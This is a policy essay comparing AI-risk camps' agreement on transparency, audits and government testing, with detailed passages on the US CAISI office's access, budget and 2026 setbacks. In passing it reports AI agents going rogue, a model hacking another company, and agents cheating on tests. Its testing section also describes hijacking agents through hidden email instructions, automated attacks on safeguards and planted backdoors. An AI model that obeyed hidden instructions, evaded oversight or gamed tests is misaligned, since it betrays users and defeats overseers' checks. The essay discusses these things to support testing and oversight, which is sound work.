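Two months later the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. It grew out of a workshop that CSET hosted in July 2025, which Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the article from conversations with the others, and Kapoor, Larsen, Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised it with him until it represented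 all their views.

Five of its eleven points are mainly forecasts, and the other six concern safety and policy. On transparency, the authors agree that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and should publish detailed reports explaining why they believe their systems are safe. They also agree that independent auditors should evaluate the systems regularly during training and again at the end. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and safe harbours for outside researchers, meaning legal protection for honest safety testing.

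The authors also want governments to have enough technical expertise to follow the industry. Officials could evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake, and coordinate defences that must come from outside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list had not included government model testing.

Finally, both sides think that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would hinder oversight. A company could automate its own research and improve its models very quickly without telling anyone. AI 2027 predicts that this automation will set off an "intelligence explosion", while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold progress back. Both sides want information about capabilities, safety techniques, test results and incidents to reach the public quickly.

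The other three points of agreement are that nobody has solved how to align AI with human values, that no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. The second point restricts how people use AI, so the agreement goes a little beyond capacity building.

The joint essay is good evidence that people can disagree sharply about the long-term future and still want many of the same measures now. It is weaker evidence that those measures would survive the drafting of a law, because the six researchers were on friendly terms and did not have to settle who would pay the auditors, what a company could redact, or what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

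### What each side has proposed since

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the two Princeton authors' account of AI and jobs but thought that the dangers justified "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell. They responded in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens those who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

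By that standard, they considered voluntary testing before a model's release fairly mild, and useful if it gave defenders more time. They also called chip export controls modest, although their 2025 essay had listed export controls as an example of nonproliferation. They still opposed licensing and limits on open models. They argued that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions can gain a few months at most. They wanted governments to use that time to strengthen the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids.

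This is softer than their 2025 position. They also complained that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours, even though both camps wanted all three. Resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate, whereas the executive branch can restrict companies by itself. If they are right, the main obstacle in Washington is the government's limited capacity to act, which more agreement among experts won't fix.

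The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, asked for much more in *AI 2040*, its proposal of July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would trace existing chips (the planners think 98.5% could be found) and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome the openness and competition, but licensed data centres are a form of nonproliferation, which they have argued would need unprecedented international coordination.

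In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) made two recommendations to a Senate subcommittee. The first was to dramatically improve transparency, which both camps support. He complained that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue swarms of AI agents, and had only six days on the premises. The second was to move computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. Kokotajlo suggested a share of 10% as an example and wanted the US government to intervene.

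That same month, Narayanan moved partway towards his position. Narayanan saw no sign that an intelligence explosion was near, but he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could break human control. He thought such a loop was arguably a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power.

The two agendas compare as follows in late 2026.

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2027 authors | Result |
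|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Yes, for frontier developers | Yes, and eventually all AI research made public | Agreement |
| Independent audits | Yes, during and after training | Yes, during and after training | Agreement |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Safe harbours for researchers | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Technical expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
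| Wider use of AI in the economy | Generally good | Generally good | Agreement |
| Government model testing | Yes, but no power to approve releases | Yes, plus inspection of licensed data centres | Partial agreement |
| Research funding | More for risks that arise in use | Object to shifting money away from catastrophic risks | Partial agreement |
| International cooperation | Yes, but not to limit who can build AI | Yes, including a treaty to slow development | Partial agreement |
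| Defences outside AI companies | The main protection | Useful for some risks, but not against misaligned AI | Partial agreement |
| Chip controls | Modest, but weak against the spread of dangerous abilities | Open to treaties that keep chips from rogue states | Partial agreement |
| Open models and competition | Promote both, cautiously | No ban aimed only at open models; let dozens of companies catch up | Partial agreement |
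| Limits on self-improvement | Narayanan would regulate a fully closed loop | Cut the computing power that goes into it now | Partial agreement |
| Licensing of AI development | Oppose | Put chips in licensed data centres | Conflict |
| Delaying superintelligence | Oppose drastic measures that presuppose it | Delay it until 2040 by treaty | Conflict |

### How faster progress affects the agreement

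One of the joint forecasts in the Asterisk essay is already out of date. The essay's authors all expected that in early 2029 the world would probably still look much as it did in 2025, that people would still do most jobs, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a longstanding result on a related problem. The same month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) concluded that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Three months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Even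 allowing for Alpöge's guidance, these results are inconsistent with a forecast that AI would make no independent discoveries before 2029.

The forecast about jobs has held up better. In May 2026, unemployment in the United States was below 5% and economic growth was average. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned in their 2025 guide that a breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, which is about AI's effects rather than its capabilities.

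The AI 2027 authors have moved their forecasts earlier. In the joint essay, the middle estimates for when AI could do virtually everything the best humans can were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his estimate for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. By August, the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) shows that by November its members expected AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028.

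Most of the shared measures do not depend on the 2029 forecast. The joint essay says transparency is beneficial even if recursive self-improvement never happens, and audits, incident reports and expert officials are useful whether progress is fast or slow. The forecast does affect how soon governments need these measures. An office that began hiring when the joint essay appeared and took three years to find its staff would be ready just before 2029, which would be too late by the AI 2027 authors' new dates.

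The concern about secret gains has become more urgent. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. With substantial uncertainty, it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code. Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, supposedly because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. So the public learned of the acceleration but, without the evidence METR saw, could not check the reasoning behind the estimate.

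Full publication would give the techniques to every competitor and foreign government, a drawback the joint authors did not discuss. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends making all research public anyway and accepts that this gives up strong protection for algorithmic secrets. A milder law could require companies to publish how much AI speeds up their research but let them show the methods only to auditors. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably find that easier to support.

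Two other positions depend more heavily on slow progress. The joint authors welcomed the spread of AI through the economy because they expected AI to mostly remain a tool until it could match top humans in all areas. If AI reaches that level in 2028, the AI 2027 authors have little reason to keep welcoming its spread. Narayanan and Kapoor supported open models, but only "for now". Narayanan (2026) has since written in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. As of September, he did not think this had happened. In a chart Anthropic published of its own work, the share at the highest level of automation was still zero.

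The forecast may have had its largest effect on what the joint essay left out. Because the AI 2027 authors expected to have several years, they could sign a list with almost no restrictions and argue about the rest later. Ten months afterwards, Kokotajlo told the Senate there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. In the same speech, he still called for the transparency he had agreed on with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he now also asked for limits on computing power.

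## How to tell whether other skeptics accept a measure

Six researchers wrote the joint essay in Asterisk, and two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, object to being called skeptics. A government that wants to know whether skeptics will accept its testing office or reporting law has to look at other people. Many of them are less friendly to such measures, and a few have enough influence to block them.

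### Four strengths of evidence

Evidence that someone accepts a measure can be weak or strong. From weakest to strongest:

1. They endorse the idea. They might say that the government ought to understand the most powerful AI models.
2. They endorse a text. A bill or an order settles who must do what, by when, and what happens to anyone who refuses. Most disagreements only come out at this stage.
3. They vote money. A legislator who does this has less to spend on something else. People outside the legislature can't vote, but they can name a sum and campaign for it.
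4. They keep up their support once somebody uses the measure. A testing office might delay a popular model, or it might find nothing alarming for five years. Either would give its lukewarm friends a reason to leave.

A signature on a general statement is the weakest evidence on this list, because the signer gives up nothing and every contested detail stays open. Two people can both sign "the government should test AI models" when one mainly wants tests for racial bias and the other wants Congress to forbid such tests. Companies that favoured transparency in principle still lobbied over the details of California's SB 53. The organisers also choose whom to ask, and nobody publishes the names of those who declined.

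Skeptics who say they won't oppose a measure may still do so, even when the text is nearly finished. In May 2026 the White House was about to issue an order under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until late March, attended briefings on the order that week. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) relays reports that Sacks indicated at the briefings that he would not oppose the testing framework. He then telephoned Trump to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump postponed the signing when technology executives were already travelling to the ceremony.

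Each piece of evidence should include its date and the version of the measure the person had in mind. It should also come from an actual skeptic, because a vote for a testing office by someone who already fears AI doesn't show whether skeptics would vote for one.

### Critics of language models

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, probably the best-known scientists who doubt that today's language models lead to general intelligence, want very different things from governments.

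In a February 2025 headline on Fortune's page of his articles, Marcus said the most underreported story in AI was that "pure scaling", or making models bigger, had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. He still favored stronger testing. When Trump signed a narrower version of the testing order in June 2026, Marcus (2026), in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, called the order a real step in the right direction but complained that the testing was too weak. It covered little besides cybersecurity, and companies could ignore it because it was voluntary, which he thought defeated the purpose.

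Marcus's comment is about a specific text, so it is better evidence than a signature. He supports government testing but dislikes making it voluntary, so his comment shouldn't be cited as support for that feature. His objection shouldn't worry sponsors of a modest measure much, since he is unlikely to oppose a measure that gives him part of what he wants.

LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the New York Times in January 2026 that the industry's emphasis on large language models risked a "dead end", according to a summary in NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). His politics are opposed to Marcus's. When Anthropic warned in November 2025 about a cyberattack carried out with AI, LeCun told a US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company promotes because they hurt its competitors. According to Fortune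 (2025), LeCun saw the warning as a way to get legislators to limit open models.

In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. At a trade fair in Paris, LeCun compared the block to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

LeCun's "Safety yes" is a very general endorsement that doesn't commit him to any of the five families of measures. But his two complaints suggest he would fight versions that let a government or a competitor use a warning as grounds for restricting access. He might tolerate an office that could do nothing with its test results except publish them, but he would have much less reason to tolerate one that ran identical tests and whose findings were used for export controls.

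### Critics of present harms

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together without understanding them. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, Bender, Gebru and two co-authors published a reply. They thought the letter's talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing. They still asked for regulation to enforce transparency, including a duty to document and disclose training data and model architecture.

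Their demand goes further than most of the transparency duties that safety advocates have proposed, which concern tests for dangerous abilities and plans for handling them. A company could comply fully with such a duty without disclosing whose writing it used.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, warned in its 2023 survey of the field that audits, another popular measure, could entrench the industry's power and distract from structural remedies. Safety advocates therefore can't assume that AI Now would support an agreement with their critics that relies on independent auditors.

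Both statements are from 2023 and express views about ideas, so neither shows whether these critics accept a particular 2026 bill. They do give a reason to check whether a bill covers training data or discrimination in hiring, or only weapons and loss of control.

A measure that wins over one group of skeptics can lose another. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, supports a much larger CAISI. But its brief, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), recommends that Congress explicitly bar the office from work on diversity, equity and inclusion. As an example of what went wrong under President Biden, Mahmood cites a NIST framework that instructed developers how to confront "harmful biases" against demographic groups or people with disabilities. Under such a ban, CAISI could still test whether a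 chatbot helps with anthrax, but probably not whether a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants, which is the kind of failure that Bender, Gebru and AI Now most want somebody to look for.

### Free-market groups

Free-market think tanks oppose regulation more consistently than they doubt AI, and they tend to specify which measures they would accept and which they would reject. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), published by the James Madison Institute in Florida, opposes a plan the White House was discussing to have security agencies review models before release. It argues that a government able to hold back a company's product can extract concessions in return for approval, at first about cyber weapons and later perhaps about what a model may say.

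Loesel nevertheless wants the government to keep using CAISI. The office already tests models before release, and companies take part voluntarily. They could agree to hand over models with new abilities a few weeks early. Loesel likes that this would need no new legislation or legal authority.

This is fairly strong evidence, since it endorses an existing programme by name and suggests a timetable. But it doesn't show support for a bill that writes CAISI into law, and Loesel doesn't ask for more money. Listing the James Madison Institute as a supporter of "government testing" without stating those limits would be a mistake.

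The case of the R Street Institute, a similar group in Washington, illustrates a different mistake, which is to assume that skeptics accept a measure because they haven't objected to it. In 2026 the institute attacked an order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that told state agencies to develop certifications for companies selling AI to the state. The order had those companies attest to their policies on matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy" without defining the terms. It set no threshold for compliance, gave rejected companies no appeal, and applied the same criteria to a tool that summarises meetings as to one that predicts crime. Newsom had also issued it without going through the legislature.

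None of this is about CAISI, incident reports or research grants, so it can't count as support for them. It could still help someone draft a transparency duty. A bill with defined terms, evidence behind its thresholds, an appeals process, public hearings and lighter requirements for low-risk tools would avoid most of R Street's complaints about the California order, though R Street might still oppose it for some other reason.

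### David Sacks, who thinks AI is powerful

Sacks matters more than any of these critics because he has repeatedly influenced what the White House does. By September 2026 he was chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He is easy to mistake for a capability skeptic. In August 2025 he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His reason, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), was that several strong American models were competing, so the fear that one would dominate all the others looked far-fetched. He added that this could change. In September 2026 he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

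Yet in August 2026, arguing with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Sacks wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks argued against a regulatory agency, which he likened to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait for approval while China, which would accept no such constraint, moved ahead.

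So doubt about AI and dislike of rules are separate, and all four combinations exist.

| | Wants stricter rules for AI companies | Opposes new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that language models lead to general intelligence | Gary Marcus | Yann LeCun |
| Thinks frontier AI is or will soon be extremely powerful | Daniel Kokotajlo | David Sacks |

A startling test result might change Marcus's or LeCun's forecast, but it gives Sacks no reason to trust a regulator, and it might even strengthen his worry about who would control such a technology. The text of the measure, however, could change his mind.

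Sacks's responses to the two 2026 orders show how much a text has to change to win his support. Kahn, citing Politico, reports that Sacks told Trump in May that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. On 2 June, Trump signed a narrower order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a voluntary 30-day review. Sacks praised the order, and *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes his reason, which is that the order expressly forbids any new licensing or preclearance regime.

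But the May draft had a similar clause, which its drafters included to answer this objection. Lawfare quotes wording from the draft that rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing. The disclaimer therefore probably doesn't explain why Sacks opposed one order and welcomed the other. The shorter review and narrower scope are more likely explanations. Anyone negotiating with a skeptic should compare the version he rejected with the version he accepted, and not rely only on the reason he gives.

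Sacks accepted the text of the June order, but he hasn't accepted independent auditors or anything resembling an approval process. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval regime in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also questioned METR's independence. He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies.

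Supporters of incident reporting can use that last argument. A court can't hold a company liable for harm unless somebody can establish what its system did, and reports and preserved records make this easier. Someone who wants liability to replace regulation therefore has a reason to want good records, though Sacks has not drawn that conclusion.

### Support for testing on the American right

The strongest evidence of acceptance concerns CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the Republican-majority US House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill to give the office a basis in law. The bill, by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody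 yet knew how much the office needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he also favoured a higher figure.

The committee also unanimously approved mild versions of incident reporting and transparency duties. One would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track AI flaws and vulnerabilities, and the other would have it set up a pilot programme to develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models. A bill to make the NAIRR permanent passed 29 to 0.

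Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also told Obernolte at a hearing on 22 July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the people who can test AI models could easily earn more in private companies. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also reports that Obernolte repeated his estimate that day that the real need was closer to $100 million a year. Kratsios didn't endorse a figure. He told the same committee that overall federal funding for research would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, and he didn't indicate where more money for CAISI would come from.

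Mahmood's brief for the AFPI, published in March, did name a sum, $50 million to $100 million a year. It also recommended hiring technical staff faster and setting up a way for companies to voluntarily send CAISI confidential reports on where AI is heading.

Mahmood argues in the brief that a small team of analysts could have foreseen the AI industry's shortage of electricity years in advance, and that the government could then have removed the regulations behind it sooner. Government expertise would have this benefit even if nobody built a dangerous model, so it would satisfy the IPCC's rule of not counting the disputed benefit. It also appeals to people who want fewer regulations, which gives CAISI's supporters a good argument besides the risk of bioweapons.

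Spending has been much lower than any of these figures. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law set aside "up to" $10 million for the office's work. The amount was the same in each of the two previous years. The House passed the package that included this money by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to the blogger fedbudgetguy in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Those votes are almost no evidence of support for CAISI, because the package also funded many other programmes, and few members would have voted against them all to stop a $10 million item. The unanimous committee vote is better evidence, even though it provided no money, because the members were voting on CAISI alone.

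The support may also depend on other provisions in the same bill. Obernolte was working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a draft that would combine provisions on CAISI and the NAIRR with one overriding many state AI laws. A legislator might vote for that package mainly to override the state laws.

Many of these supporters may also not be capability skeptics. The AFPI calls AI a revolution. At the July hearing, Obernolte said CAISI's work was urgent, citing OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had gone out of control and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Conservatives like these have accepted a testing office without accepting regulation, but that doesn't show that someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would pay for one.

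CAISI has kept its budget through a change of president and a change of name, but it can't hold back a model's release. The hardest test of its support in Congress would come if its findings cost a large American company months of sales, and that hasn't happened yet.

### What surveys can add

Surveys measure support for ideas, so they are at best the weakest kind of evidence. They can still show whether politicians who oppose a measure represent their voters' views.

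On the American right, they may not. In May 2026, the day after Trump postponed the first order, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters. Of those polled, 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. That week more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to test *and approve* powerful models.

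Kahn reported the percentages without the sample size or the exact questions, and the institute campaigns on existential risk, so the figures deserve some caution. Surprisingly, the power to block drew more support than testing, although the argument for capacity building rests on the assumption that people will accept a test more readily than a ban. The mention of a national security threat may explain this, since few people would say that the government should allow such a threat.

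Larger surveys with published methods also find that the public wants more regulation, but their questions are broader. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% said not far enough. Among 1,013 American AI experts, whom Pew found largely through conference programmes, 56% said the same. In the spring of 2025 Gallup surveyed over 3,000 adults, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Neither result shows whether people want to pay for a testing office, since someone worried about privacy or jobs could give the same answers as someone worried about extinction.

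Experts have given opinions on more specific practices. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues, in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, asked 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society for their views on 50 such practices, and 51 people replied. Nearly all (98%) agreed that the leading companies should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit them. But the sample was small, the researchers had chosen people already working on such questions, and the statements covered what companies should do, not what a government should require or fund.

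A more useful survey would ask about each measure separately and state its cost and limits. It might ask, "Should the government spend $100 million a year on an office that tests AI models, if companies could release the models regardless of the results?" It would also ask how likely respondents think it is that AI will help someone build a biological weapon in the next ten years. If most of those who answered "very unlikely" still wanted the office at that price, its supporters could fairly say that skeptics accept the idea, and could then ask what they think of the bill.

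## How to build government capacity to test AI models

The House science committee voted to put CAISI into law but did not settle how much money the office needs. That depends on how much it has to do besides running tests. It has to get access to the models first, and somebody has to understand the results and act on them.

### From access to publication

CAISI negotiates for access to models because it can't compel developers to hand them over. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described the main kind of agreement, a memorandum of understanding. The developer gives CAISI access to a model before and after release, and CAISI shares its results confidentially so the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service so that testers can try to bypass those safeguards. Other agreements, with organisations such as RAND and SecureBio, give CAISI access to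 private benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and keeping it private makes it less likely that a model was trained on the answers.

Testers then have to turn a worry into something they can measure. For example, a stranger might hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. To test for this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Testers can hide an instruction in an email, for instance, and see whether the agent obeys the email instead of its user. Weapons risks are harder to test for, because the necessary expertise is spread across several agencies. CAISI therefore chairs a task force called TRAINS, whose members include the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health.

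A model may fail a test only because it lacked the right tools. An agent's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, points out that testers have to experiment to find the set-up that gets the most out of each model. Testers also have to experiment to find the attacks that work best against a model's safeguards. CAISI built an automated system that searches for attacks and keeps improving them, to measure how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST warned that security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are against an attacker who adapts. Even a thorough search shows only the minimum a model can do, since someone with more time or better tools might get further.

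High scores can also mislead. CAISI has published research on how agents cheat in tests. According to IFP, evaluators must read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. They must also measure uplift, or what the model adds, before they can tell whether a score is alarming.

Next, someone has to brief the officials who can act. IFP says these briefings are infrequent and sanitised because the government has too few experts to give them. It says many critical questions go unanswered, such as whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws an attacker could exploit.

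The last step is to publish the test results and methods. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's models described security weaknesses that any business considering them would want to know about. Outside researchers can find mistakes in a test only if they can read how the office ran it.

### What can be ready before a dangerous model exists

Most of this work can start years ahead, though every stage has a part that can't.

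| Stage | Can be ready beforehand | Has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Signed agreements, waivers, secure computers | The model itself |
| Design | Test environments and tasks for known dangers | Tests for abilities nobody foresaw |
| Drawing out ability | Practised staff, software that searches for attacks | The tools and prompts that suit this model |
| Interpretation | Measurements of what people can do without AI | Reading what the model actually did |
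| Briefing | A list of officials with clearance, and a timetable | The findings, and any decision |
| Publication | Rules on what to withhold | The report |

An office can't fully check a test for an ability that no model has yet. If every model fails, the models may lack the ability or the test may be bad. Testers can partly get around this by checking themselves against a known answer, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) in a model and seeing whether colleagues find it. IFP describes testing for backdoors as an open research problem that could usefully occupy many more people than its estimate allows for.

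IFP also expects tests to stay usable for many years before they need major updates, so an office could hire engineers to build them and later reassign those engineers. That looks optimistic, because evaluators learn little from a test once every new model passes it.

The choice of tests determines whether building this capacity is a no-regret measure. Tests of whether AI agents can be hijacked are useful even if AI never becomes dangerous, because hijacked agents are a problem for ordinary businesses. A test of whether a model can help make nerve gas is harder to justify to someone who thinks the answer will always be no. A long run of negative results would still give that skeptic evidence for his view, provided the office published them.

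### What a testing office costs

IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave it. In fiscal 2026 the office had about $15 million, of which Congress had provided $10 million. The other $5 million was half of a loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

A limited version of the office would need $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. IFP's "equipped" version, which could do everything in the plan, would need $84 million.

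| Part of the equipped version | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing power | About $32 million |
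| Total | $84 million |

The four main tasks would cost $52 million in total. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, that would pay for nearly 150 people. With these resources, the office would test more models more often and help the intelligence agencies decide what to look for abroad. It would also help run a centre where banks and utilities could report AI-enabled attacks and warn one another.

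The total is a rough estimate. IFP assumed the same salary for all staff, which it admits overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. It budgets computing power at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million. That could be too little if testers have to run agents for days at a time and try many set-ups. But a government that wanted only tests for dangerous abilities could spend less by leaving out some of the work on standards and trade.

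IFP also signed a letter, published in April by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that asked Congress to raise funding for NIST and CAISI but did not specify an amount. The 26 signatories ranged from AI safety groups to the software company Workday. CAISI's $10 million was about 0.5% of NIST's budget.

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million for CAISI, almost exactly the cost of the limited version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at hacking. Congress may provide less. The House spending bill would cut NIST's main research programmes by $119 million, to $725 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The two-year loan ended with fiscal 2026. In November, ABC News' *Staff at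 the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the office's allocation at $10 million a year.

The administration could find more money for CAISI without waiting for Congress. According to IFP, NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of a research account of roughly $1.1 billion, and other agencies could pay CAISI for tests. But a NIST laboratory that lost money to CAISI would have to cut some of its own work.

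### How the British office compares

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. The two ratios differ mainly because Transformer counted the loan, and both imply that UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million. IFP's equipped version would therefore cost about as much as UK AISI already does. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

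UK AISI seems to get results with this money. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released its Mythos and Fable models, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since its agreements provide for confidential results.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer it has more influence than CAISI because it works closely with the rest of the government. It contributes to regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A larger budget would not give CAISI such connections.

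### What went wrong in 2026

As far as the public record shows, CAISI's troubles in 2026 had to do with who ran the office, what it could tell the public and who listened to it, rather than with a test that missed something dangerous.

In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and there was still no permanent head by early November.

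Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May, a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Six days later the announcement had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the link led to an error message and, later, to CAISI's own site. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. Deleting the page didn't cancel the agreements, but outsiders could no longer tell whether they were still in force. A public register of agreements, with the dates of any changes, would have let them check.

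In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, and the public learned of it only through unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, which described a pause while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. The pause might have lasted only a few weeks, but in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the office was still not publishing its research. Later that month the office released its draft practices for measuring uplift, but a method alone doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

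On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). He accepted secrecy where national security required it and praised the NSA's expertise. He argued, mainly on commercial grounds, that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. A skeptic could accept this argument because it doesn't depend on any forecast of catastrophe.

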